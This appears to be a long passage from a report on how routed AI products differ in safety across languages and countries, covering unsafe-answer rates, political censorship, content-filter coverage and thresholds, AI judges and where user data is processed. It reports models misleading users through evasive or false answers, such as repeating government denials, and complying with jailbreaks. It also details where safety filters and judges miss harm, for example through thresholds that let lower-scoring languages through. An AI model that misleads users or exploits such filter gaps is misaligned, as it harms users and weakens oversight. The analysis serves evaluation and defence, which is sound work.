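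Adaptation can also leave a model's ability to recognise harm intact. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify requests as safe or harmful in seven South-East Asian languages. SEA-LION v4, which is based on Gemma 3 27B, scored 97.4 out of 100 on everyday requests about local culture, and Gemma scored 97.0. On general requests, SEA-LION scored 88.5 and Gemma scored 87.5. Some of the researchers work for AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION. The test measured whether models recognised harmful requests, not whether they refused them.

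YandexGPT is the most striking case of a local model doing better on local subjects. The table separates general risks, such as crime and privacy, from sensitive regional subjects, such as politics and disputed history. Each rate is Goloburda and colleagues' published count of unsafe answers divided by the number of requests of that type.

| Model | General risks, Russian | Regional subjects, Russian | General risks, Kazakh | Regional subjects, Kazakh |
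|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT | 7.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude | 0.7% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 28.0% | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6% | 32.5% | 7.6% | 23.2% |

In Russian, YandexGPT gave unsafe answers less than a fifth as often as GPT-4o on regional subjects, but more than twice as often on general risks. A Russian speaker might therefore be safer asking YandexGPT about an ethnic conflict and GPT-4o about something that could help a criminal. The overall scores, 93.6% safe for YandexGPT and 87.6% for GPT-4o, don't show that GPT-4o did better on general risks.

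YandexGPT's advantage on regional subjects nearly vanished in Kazakh, where Claude and GPT-4o had similar rates. The Kazakh set left out the questions about Russia, which may explain part of the change. Still, a company that chose YandexGPT for all of Kazakhstan because of its results in Russian would expose Kazakh speakers more to general risks and give them almost no extra protection from local ones.

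### Political censorship and dangerous help

Evasion may also partly explain YandexGPT's good results. Goloburda and colleagues noticed that it often told users it didn't know or that they should look online. It sometimes did so in Russian when the question was in Kazakh, which led them to suspect a filter outside the model. Because refusals counted as safe, a model could do well on regional subjects by avoiding politics.

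People also disagree about what counts as a safe answer to a political question, while few would disagree about instructions for building a bomb. Tasawong and colleagues give the example of criticism of Thailand's royal family, which some annotators might consider safe and others unsafe. They added a "sensitive" label for cases without a clear majority.

The largest comparison of how models handle politics and dangerous requests is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026). They sent 15 models statements and questions drawn from a set of 1,118 and collected more than 700,000 replies in 13 languages. They distinguished "hard moderation", an outright refusal, from "soft moderation", an answer that evades the question, adds excessive disclaimers, leaves out important details or misleads.

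On average, the models moderated 70% of generally dangerous or abusive requests, 53% of hate speech, 17% of political statements and 13% of religious ones. The hate speech rates include replies that disagreed with the user, which count as soft moderation. For example, the researchers counted a reply as moderated when the model objected to a user calling gay people a burden on society, though many people would call that a good answer.

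Chinese models withheld far more on subjects related to China. DeepSeek's online version moderated 47.2% of requests on these subjects, compared with 20.4% for the other online models. On religion in China, it moderated 41.4%, while GPT-4o mini moderated 1.7%. Some answers were also false. When asked about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, Alibaba's Qwen 3 repeated the Chinese government's denials in what looked like a normal answer.

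Political filtering in these models, as in Apple's version for China, predicts little about how they handle dangerous requests, so it can't replace testing them on such requests. DeepSeek had one of the lowest unsafe response rates on MultiJail, while Alibaba's Qwen2 72B complied with 61.5% of the jailbreak attacks that Chae and colleagues ran. The tests differ too much to compare the two results directly.

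### The same model in different places

Lipphardt and colleagues also tested whether location mattered by connecting to the online models through 12 countries. Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with a global average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, and only three of the eight online models answered: DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated more than any other model in the study. The higher rate could therefore reflect which models were available in Russia, rather than models treating Russians differently. A routed product that replaces models in countries where they are unavailable would have the same effect.

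Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time for requests from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The researchers used a random half of the statements in each test, so countries may not have received the same set, and they asked each question only once. The gap between India and Brazil is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the cause is unknown.

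Language affected moderation too. Averaged across the models and locations, soft moderation was most common in Zulu, at 24.9%, and refusal was most common in German, at 13.3%. Zulu speakers may therefore have more trouble noticing that a model has left something out.

In a rare comparison, researchers tested DeepSeek V3 both through DeepSeek's API and on their own servers. According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, the local copy was more cautious, with a relative difference of 15.2%. The detailed results show the opposite for soft moderation, which was 26.8% through the API and 23.2% locally. The figure for religion in China was also higher through the API, at 41.4% compared with about 24% locally. Outright refusals were slightly more common locally, at 4.0% compared with 3.5%.

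Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the online service may have extra safety layers. Different default settings could also contribute, since the researchers didn't change them. Either way, an operator who tests DeepSeek through its API and then runs a local copy can't assume that the results still apply.

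## Do the filters around the models cover every language?

Using the same filter on every route could narrow the gap between models, because the weaker model's harmful answers would have to pass the same check as the stronger one's. But commercial filters cover some languages much better than others. Amazon lists Swahili but not Yoruba among the languages its broadest harm filter covers, and Microsoft trained and tested its filter in eight languages, none of them African. Outside English, some filters miss more harmful requests and others block more harmless ones.

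### How a filter decides

An input filter checks the request before the model answers, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. An output filter is meant to catch such answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, after several paragraphs, becomes instructions for making a chemical.

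Many filters estimate the probability that text is harmful, and the product acts when that probability reaches a threshold. It might block the request, hand it to a fallback model or send it to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter may have to decide before the answer is complete. Lenin and colleagues' filter scores every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer at the first token t where

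p_t ≥ 0.975 or min(p_{t−1}, p_t) ≥ 0.70

The filter stops an answer after one very high score or two fairly high scores in a row. If the scores run 0.20, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72, 0.81, it stops the answer at the last token. If the same answer in another language scored 0.1 lower at every token, the filter would let the whole answer through.

An output filter can also fail by giving too little weight to the output. Lenin and colleagues tested a conventionally trained filter on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had learned to judge the request. Extra training on such pairs reduced the problem. An operator who used the first version alongside an input filter would have had two checks on the request and very little check on the answer, and both filters could fail together in a language they handled poorly.

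Thresholds don't transfer easily between vendors either. To compare commercial filters, Tasawong and colleagues had to convert Microsoft's scale of 0 to 7 and Google's scale of 0 to 3 into scores between 0 and 1, the range that OpenAI's filter already uses.

### Thresholds set in English

Filters can have the same calibration problem as routers, because a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in every language. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* on 25 open "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer and can serve as routers or filters. The models answered equivalent questions in English and 13 other languages, on tasks that included content safety.

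For each model, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same thresholds, accuracy was 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in Tamil was twice that in English. Averaged over the 13 languages, the models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points but their confidence fell by only 1.8. The mismatch was largest for safety questions in Swahili, where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points.

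A separate threshold for each language fixes much of this. With 500 labelled examples per language, accuracy on new questions returned to 94.9%. But fewer answers then passed the threshold. In English, 85% had passed, and keeping 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60%. The operator would have to send the remaining cases to a person or a better model, or block them.

The underlying model also mattered. The eight decision models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. For someone buying a filter for Tamil speakers, the model it was built on is therefore a better guide than its position on an English leaderboard.

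Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a filter is missing harm or blocking too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an input filter from Astroware AI, gives how often each error occurs. The table shows these rates for the smaller of the filter's two versions.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
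| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| South-East Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The last two groups did worse on both counts, so changing the threshold could reduce one problem only by worsening the other. The published averages are consistent with a test that included Hindi as the only Indic language and Thai as the only South-East Asian one, so these rates may not apply to Bengali or Indonesian.

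Suppose ten out of 1,000 requests in Hindi are harmful. At these rates, the filter would flag about nine of the ten, along with 678 harmless requests. In English, it would flag about 219 harmless requests. Ordinary questions are probably easier to classify than those in a safety test, so the filter should flag fewer harmless requests in real use.

An early version of the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Adding translated harmless examples reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

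### What "supported" means

Amazon's Bedrock service offers filters in two tiers. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier covers many more languages, but the list varies by function. The table counts the entries in AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which lists some languages more than once, in different scripts.

| Function | Entries in the broadest list | Swahili | Yoruba |
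|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content and prompt attacks | 84 | Supported | Not listed |
| Topics the operator has banned | 100 | Supported | Not listed |
| Personal and other sensitive information | 17 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Banned words | 3 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Whether an answer matches its source | 3 | Not listed | Not listed |

For harmful content, AWS marks 17 entries "optimized and supported", meaning it has tuned and tested the filter for them. The other 67, including Swahili, are only "supported", meaning AWS has tested the filter in those languages but hasn't tuned it. The list gives no error rates, so an operator can't tell how many harmful Swahili requests the filter missed in those tests. AWS strongly recommends that customers run their own tests, and warns that the filters "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported".

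The neighbour in Mombasa who asks in Swahili about cleaners would therefore have a tested harm filter if the operator chose the Standard tier, and an ineffective one if it chose Classic. Even with Standard, Swahili isn't on the list for the personal information filter. Hindi typed in Latin letters is also only partly covered, because it is on the list for banned topics but not the one for harmful content.

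According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, customers with a filter on the Classic tier must change its settings to get the Standard tier. They must also accept cross-region inference, so wider language coverage can affect where their data are processed.

Microsoft trained and tested its content-safety models in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in other languages, but the quality might vary. Custom categories, which let customers define new kinds of content to block, work well only in English. The same system powers the filters on OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud, so these limits apply even when the model itself is excellent in a language outside that list, such as Swahili.

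Meta's Llama Guard also supports eight languages, which *PL-Guard* (2025) lists. Six are the same as Microsoft's, but Llama Guard has Hindi and Thai instead of Japanese and Chinese. If an operator sent Thai users to a model with Microsoft's filter and Japanese users to one with Llama Guard, neither group would have a filter built for their language.

A filter that covers a language may also miss differences between the places where people use it. *TWGuard* (2026) points out that researchers usually test filters by language and not by locale, so a good score in Chinese may not hold for the way people write in Taiwan. Laws also differ from place to place. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built a test from 17 regional regulatory sources, each in its original language, because translated English requests can't show whether a filter recognises a breach of local rules. Their 13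 language settings include Arabic, Turkish and Canadian French but no South Asian or sub-Saharan African language.

### How well filters work outside English

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and compared it with other filters, including commercial ones. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and XSafety.

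| Filter | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| Google | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| OpenAI | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |

Llama Guard 3 lost less than two points outside English on MultiJail, but 35 on XSafety. OpenAI's filter beat Google's on XSafety in English but scored about half as much in the other languages, so an operator who compared the two only in English would have picked the worse one for users of other languages. The companies may have improved their filters since then.

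PolyGuard was released with its own test, PolyGuardPrompts, which has since become standard. On harmful requests, PolyGuard scored 87.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. Later filters have barely improved on PolyGuard's score. In November 2026 PolyGuard still led the comparison in *PGuard* (2026), with 86.9, and the larger version of Astroware's input filter scored 88.0. Scores on harmful answers have improved more, from 74.1 for PolyGuard to 83.1 for the multilingual version of Lenin and colleagues' filter. Both filters were trained on PolyGuard's training data, which shares a source with the test, so they may do worse on other material.

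A filter's multilingual score means little without the name of the test, because many filters do much worse on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic language. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84.1 on PolyGuardPrompts and 52.0 on RTP-LX, while WildGuard scored 76.9 and 55.2. Part of the drop may come from a difference in purpose, since an insult isn't a request for dangerous help. Astroware left RTP-LX out of its own tests for that reason.

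Test scores also depend on whether a person or a language model translated the questions. Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions in both kinds of translation, and the models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the gap with English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. On PolyGuardPrompts, which the researchers had a language model translate into Swahili, accuracy fell by less than two points. On RTP-LX, which people had translated, it fell by 37. The tasks differ, so translation can't explain the whole contrast, but a company could easily get a reassuring result for Swahili by having a language model translate its English test.

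Azime and colleagues based the AfriGuard requests on situations specific to African countries, and native speakers checked and corrected the machine translations. General-purpose models usually beat the specialised filters, nearly half of which did little better than guessing. Larger models weren't always better, as the 9B version of Google's ShieldGemma scored higher than the 27B version.

AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, the adapted model whose own answers scored only 55.1 for safety and risk, reached an F1 score of 90.6 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. It could be a good filter for Hausa or Swahili even if another model should write the answers. The specialised filters averaged 33% or less at sorting requests into ten kinds of harm, so a policy router that relied on one of them to treat fraud differently from violence would often apply the wrong rule.

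### The same policy in English and Farsi

Some filters let the operator write the policy in ordinary language, so the operator has to choose which language to write it in. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three of these filters with 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each written in both English and Farsi. Three models answered the questions, and each filter scored every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi.

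The scores should have been the same both times. The filter Glider gave scores that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the model that had written the answer. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. Glider sometimes criticised an answer for words that weren't in it, and in one case it assumed the user was Syrian although the question didn't mention nationality.

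FlowJudge was much more consistent, with large differences in at most 3% of cases, but it gave nearly everything a high score. A Farsi-speaking researcher rated Mistral Small's answers 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge, using the English policy, rated the Farsi answers higher, at 4.65 compared with 4.20 for the English ones. One person did all the human ratings, and only GPT-5-nano had repeated runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

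The questions also exposed a danger that a general harm filter would probably miss. Advising someone to contact their country's embassy is normally helpful, but it could put a political refugee at risk of arrest or deportation. To catch this, a filter would have to work in the user's language and also have information about their situation.

### When the judge is unreliable too

Most studies of harmful answers use an AI judge, which does much the same job as an output filter. If the judge misreads answers in some languages, researchers can mismeasure the gap between languages or miss it.

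Some judges don't return a verdict. Azime and colleagues used three models as judges and retried each blocked judgment up to three times. The table shows the share that still failed.

| Judge | Unsafe requests, English | Unsafe requests, African languages | Safe requests, English | Safe requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
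| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Claude failed on 70.8% of cases in the African languages and almost as often in English, so most of its failures weren't due to language. Gemini's failure rate was seven times as high in the African languages as in English. If researchers used Gemini and dropped the failed cases, they would lose over a third of the unsafe African-language requests and hardly any of the English ones. The lost cases might well be the most dangerous. Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol instead.

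A judge that does answer can still be wrong. In the government institutes' tests, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with people most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. It often accepted such answers. In Cantonese, it also accepted encouragement of harmful ideas if the answer gave no detailed steps.

Other studies suggest that judges are more reliable on simple decisions. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which people and a model agreed more when choosing the better of two answers than when scoring a single answer. The average Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 for choosing and 0.31 for scoring, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on choosing was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. *IndicSafeEval*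 (2026) likewise found that its judge agreed with native speakers more on whether an answer was safe than on a graded score.

A simple formula shows how much damage a weak judge can do. If u is the true unsafe response rate, s is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe, then

measured rate = s·u + f·(1 − u)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of test requests in English and 20% in Swahili. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 50% in Swahili, and it wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful in both languages. The measured rates are 10.8% and 11.6%, so the model looks almost equally safe in both languages even though it gives harmful answers twice as often in Swahili.

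Researchers can correct for this if they know s and f for each language:

u = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For Swahili, that gives (0.116 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.20, the true rate. But estimating s and f requires answers that native speakers have labelled independently, and those are scarcest in the languages where the judge is likely to be weakest. For AfriGuard, reviewers who checked the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of them. The reviewers saw the judge's label before giving their own view, which may have made them more likely to agree.

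The same weakness can affect the data that developers use to build filters. Astroware used a language model to check whether translations of harmful requests in its training data had kept their meaning. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. Astroware switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the filter's training examples in those languages had passed fewer checks than the rest.

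Tools that count refusals have similar problems. Azime and colleagues found that an existing multilingual refusal detector had an F1 score below 70 on their data, while one they trained scored above 90. But every unsafe request in that data came with a refusal and every safe one with a helpful answer. The new detector receives both the request and the answer, so it could have scored well by classifying the request alone, as Lenin and colleagues' first filter did.

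## How does the route change what happens to a user's data?

Each outside model, filter or search service on a route receives at least part of the user's request. A different route can therefore change which companies get the data, where they process it and which country's law applies. It can also change how long they keep the data and whether they may train models on it. Two users of the same product can have quite different privacy even when the answers they get are equally safe.

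### One photo on two versions of the iPhone

Suppose a man photographs a letter from his doctor and asks his iPhone what it means. In the standard version of Apple Intelligence, some tasks run entirely on the phone, and their data never leave it. If a task needs a larger model, the phone can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple designed for this purpose. In privacy terms dated 14 September 2026, Apple promises that these servers use the data only to answer the request, don't keep it afterwards and give Apple no access to it.

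Apple may still record the rough size of the request and the answer, which features the user used and how long the task took. It doesn't link these records to the user's account. If users agree to share device analytics, Apple may also study overall trends in the content, using methods meant to avoid collecting any individual's data.

The newer Siri AI can also run on Google's servers. In *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, Lovejoy reports that Google dedicates these servers to Apple, under privacy requirements that prevent either company from seeing what users ask.

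In China, the larger model is Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026) that Qwen handles harder requests in the cloud, while Apple's own models, customised for mainland China, run on the phone. MacDailyNews reports that cloud requests go to Chinese servers instead of Private Cloud Compute, though it gives no source. If that is right, a request that is too hard for the phone can only go to Alibaba. When 爱范儿 tried the November beta, Siri asked for permission before using Qwen and did not answer the question if the user refused.

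| | On the phone | Private Cloud Compute | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the request | Nobody else | Apple's server system | Alibaba |
| Where the processing happens | On the phone | On servers, with Apple's protections | Reportedly in China |
| How long the content is kept | Apple never receives it | Until the system returns the answer | Long enough to appear in the Qwen app's history, for people with a Qwen account |
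| Use for training | None by Apple | None | None, according to Alibaba |

Users outside China can also send data beyond Apple's system, because Siri can pass requests to ChatGPT. The Qwen extension works in much the same way, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI*. The main difference is that Apple's standard version also has Private Cloud Compute, which can handle some harder tasks without an outside chatbot.

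That MacRumors article is about a guide for Mac users that Apple published on 8 August and withdrew within a day. Baptista summarised the guide for Reuters before Apple withdrew it, reporting that users had to sign in to a Qwen account and that Alibaba couldn't use their material to train or improve its models. The guide didn't cover iPhones, so it is a poor basis for judging the current beta.

Alibaba announced the iPhone terms on 31 October, as reported in 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026). People no longer need a separate Qwen account because they can sign in through Apple. The phone asks for consent before it sends a question, document or picture to Qwen. Alibaba again promises not to train on requests or answers. The announcement covers both the beta and the public release planned for December.

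Alibaba could keep that promise and still store what people send. 爱范儿 reports that anyone who signs in with a Qwen account can look up past requests in the Qwen app, so Alibaba presumably keeps them for at least as long as they appear there. Signing in through Apple lets users hide their email address, but it doesn't hide the name and diagnosis on a doctor's letter they send.

Alibaba's promise also doesn't cover other companies that may receive a request. If the man uses the camera's search button on a box of tablets, the picture goes to Baidu by default, or to a shopping app such as Dewu if he has installed one and selects it. For errands such as sending a parcel, Siri can pass the request to the Qwen app, which connects to services including the retailer Taobao and the courier SF Express, according to DoNews. A courier needs a name and address, and has its own rules on how long to keep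 them.

Apple users can turn on a report that lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions. If Apple provides the same report in China, it should include requests sent to Qwen, but it can't show what Alibaba does with them afterwards.

#### Whose law applies, and to which phones

王 (2026) reports in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* that Apple's Shanghai company holds the registration for Apple Intelligence in China. Alibaba is also a Chinese company, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. A promise about training can't override that duty. Lovejoy suspects that China allows only local models so that the government can monitor their use. He based his doubts about privacy partly on a requirement to have a Qwen account, which the iPhone terms no longer include.

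The Chinese version also reaches more phones than the 2025 plan suggested. According to 爱范儿, it applies to:

- any iPhone bought in mainland China;
- an iPhone bought elsewhere, if it is in mainland China and its Apple account has a billing address there;
- an iPhone bought elsewhere, if it is in mainland China and has no Apple account signed in.

A phone that uses the Chinese version keeps it when the owner travels. Someone from Shanghai who photographs a medical letter in Paris would still send it to Qwen, and probably to China. A French visitor in Shanghai, with a French phone and account, would keep the standard version.

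### Filter checks in another country

A content filter can send a user's data abroad even when the model runs in the user's own country. Amazon Bedrock's Classic filter tier supports only three languages, so operators who want more must use the Standard tier, which requires cross-region inference. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) stated this requirement when the tiers launched, and it remains in the current documentation.

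With cross-region inference, AWS chooses a data-centre region for each filter check based on available capacity. The filter's settings stay in the region where the operator created them, but AWS warns that users' prompts and the model's answers may leave that region. AWS encrypts the data in transit and keeps it within the same "geography". An operator could run its model in Mumbai while AWS checks every question and answer in Tokyo.

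How far the data can travel depends on how AWS defines its geographies. The table gives examples from AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference*.

| Region where the operator sets up the filter | Countries where AWS may run the checks |
|---|---|
| London | UK |
| Central Canada | Canada |
| Frankfurt | Germany, Ireland, France, Sweden, Italy, Spain |
| Tel Aviv | Israel and the same six EU countries |
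| Mumbai | India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia |
| United Arab Emirates | UAE, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Australia |

Accepting cross-region inference changes nothing for an operator in London, because London is the only permitted destination. An operator in Sydney can choose between an Australian profile that keeps the checks in Sydney and an Asia-Pacific profile that spreads them over five countries. An Emirati operator's data may go to Melbourne, which AWS treats as part of the same geography.

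Whether this satisfies a data-residency rule depends on the rule. A company in Frankfurt that must keep personal data inside the EU can use the Standard tier, since all six countries apply the same EU data protection law. It can't use that tier if its contract with a German hospital requires processing in Germany. Some rules restrict only where a company stores data, and those might allow a brief check abroad.

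An Indian operator with a duty to process data in India would have to accept weaker filtering in Hindi, change the contract or run a different filter on servers in India. The Classic tier doesn't cover Hindi, and the Standard tier may send Hindi requests to four other countries. The permitted destinations from Mumbai don't include Hyderabad, AWS's other Indian region. A British operator could use the Standard tier for Hindi without sending anything abroad.

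The list contains no region in Africa or South America from which an operator can start these checks. For the neighbour in Mombasa, an assistant that used the Standard tier to cover Swahili would have to send her questions to another continent. That might be reasonable in exchange for a filter that covers her language, but an English speaker's questions wouldn't necessarily have to leave the continent if the assistant used the Classic tier.

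Keeping data in one place doesn't determine which governments can demand it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order American providers such as Amazon to hand over data they control, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. That risk exists with or without cross-region inference within Europe.

### A regional commitment that left out one supplier

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process European business customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It may not cover all of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook, because in September 2025 Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's Claude models in parts of Copilot, alongside OpenAI's.

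In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contractual terms, but it excluded Anthropic's models from the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft turned the models off by default for customers in the EU, the European Free Trade Association and the UK, and on by default for most other commercial customers. Microsoft may have changed these terms since.

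Under those terms, once an administrator in Madrid switched Claude on, Microsoft's commitment on where data was processed depended on which model an employee used. An employee could draft two reports containing the same customer's details, the first with an OpenAI model and the second with Claude. The first was inside the boundary, so Microsoft promised to keep the processing in Europe. Microsoft made no such promise for the second, although the contract still restricted what Anthropic could do with the data.

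### Routing by personal data

A policy router such as the vLLM Semantic Router can take such differences into account by ruling out models that the operator hasn't approved for the personal data in a request. Red Hat suggests this for companies that use both public models and models on their own servers. A hospital could send general questions to a strong outside model but keep every request that contains a patient's name in-house, without relying on staff to pick the right model.

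The rule is simple to write down. Model m may answer request q only if

D(q) ⊆ A(m)

D(q) is the set of types of personal data that the classifier detects in the request, and A(m) is the set of types that the operator allows model m to receive. ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In Red Hat's sample settings, a type counts as detected when the classifier's confidence reaches 0.7. The settings allow Phi-4 to receive email addresses and phone numbers, Gemma 3 to receive those and the names of organisations, and Mistral Small to receive no personal data.

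A request with a card number fails the test for all three models, so the router rejects it and asks the user to remove the number. This protects the number but leaves the user without help. An operator could avoid the refusal by adding an in-house model that is allowed to receive every type of data.

D(q) contains only what the classifier detected, which may be less than what the user wrote. If the classifier misses everything, D(q) is empty, and an empty set passes the test for every model. The router could then send a request full of personal details even to Mistral Small, which has the strictest policy in the sample. No error message appears, so the operator may never find out that the classifier failed.

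As with other filters, a single threshold could cause such failures more often in some languages than in others. Suppose 500 requests in each language contain an identity number, and the classifier finds 95% of them in English and 60% in Swahili. It would miss 25 English requests and 200 Swahili ones, so an identity number in a Swahili request would be eight times as likely to be sent out.

These rates are invented, and Red Hat gives no detection rates by language for its classifier. But there are good reasons to expect a gap. The only identity documents Red Hat names are US Social Security numbers and US driving licences. It also mentions street addresses and ZIP codes, but an address in Mombasa may consist of a neighbourhood and a nearby landmark. The classifier might not recognise India's 12-digit Aadhaar number, or might mistake it for a phone number, and the sample settings allow Phi-4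 to receive phone numbers. Amazon's personal information filter doesn't cover Swahili.

An operator can measure differences in how routes handle personal data without exposing anyone's real information. Native speakers of each language would write ordinary requests containing invented names, addresses and identity numbers, and the operator would record which model received each request. The test should include local document types and requests that mix languages, since a translated list of American examples would miss both.

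False alarms are a problem too. If the classifier often mistakes ordinary Swahili words for names, the router will send many harmless Swahili questions to the in-house model, which may be smaller and worse at refusing dangerous requests. Even with correct detection, a patient who gives her name while asking about an overdose would keep her data in the hospital but might get a less safe answer than someone who asked anonymously.

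Choosing an approved model also protects only one part of the route. The hospital might process a patient's request on its own servers but use Bedrock to filter it. If it set up a Standard-tier filter in Mumbai, AWS could process the patient's name in Tokyo.

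## How safe is a routed system as a whole?

An operator can estimate how safe a routed product is for each group of users by measuring how often each model responds unsafely in each language, then weighting those rates by how often the router picks each model for that group. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the product gives harmful answers to 2.6% of harmful requests in English and 16.8% of those in Swahili. The overall average is only 3.3% because nearly all the requests are in English.

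### Combining the routes into one rate

For a language group g, the unsafe response rate of the whole system is

H(g) = Σ π(m|g) · h(m,g)

- π(m|g) is the share of the group's harmful requests that the router sends to model m.
- h(m,g) is model m's unsafe response rate on those requests.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the models.

Suppose a product has two models. Model A is a large general-purpose model, and model B is a smaller one that its developer tuned for African languages.

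| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to model A | 90% | 20% |
| Share sent to model B | 10% | 80% |
| Unsafe response rate of model A | 2% | 4% |
| Unsafe response rate of model B | 8% | 20% |

The rates for the two groups are

H(English) = 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 8% = 2.6%

H(Swahili) = 0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 20% = 16.8%

If 95% of the harmful requests are in English, the average is 0.95 × 2.6% + 0.05 × 16.8% = 3.3%.

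The shares must be shares of harmful requests, not of all traffic, because the two can differ a lot. In the DSC benchmark, one router sent 96% of harmful requests to its weak model. If the router in this example did the same in English, the English rate would be 0.04 × 2% + 0.96 × 8% = 7.8%, three times as high, even if 90% of ordinary English questions went to model A.

A model's rate of harmful answers in a general test may also differ from its rate in the product. If the router tends to send model A the requests that model A handles badly, the true rate will be higher than the formula predicts. An operator can check by sending the test requests through the complete system and counting the harmful answers.

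### How much of the gap comes from the router?

The two groups' rates are 14.2 points apart. Part of the gap exists because Swahili requests go mostly to model B, and the rest comes from differences between the groups' rates within each model.

Demographers have a method for dividing up such a gap. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations with different mixes of people. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. For a routed system, the models take the place of age groups and the unsafe response rates take the place of death rates:

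- routing part = Σ (difference in the share sent to the model) × (the model's average rate in the two languages)
- within-model part = Σ (average share sent to the model) × (difference in the model's rate between the two languages)

| | Routing part | Within-model part |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.20 − 0.90) × 3% = −2.1 points | 0.55 × (4% − 2%) = 1.1 points |
| Model B | (0.80 − 0.10) × 14% = 9.8 points | 0.45 × (20% − 8%) = 5.4 points |
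| Total | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |

*Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, uses a related method and calls the two parts "differential exposure" and "differential vulnerability". In these terms, Swahili speakers are more exposed to the weaker model and more vulnerable with either model.

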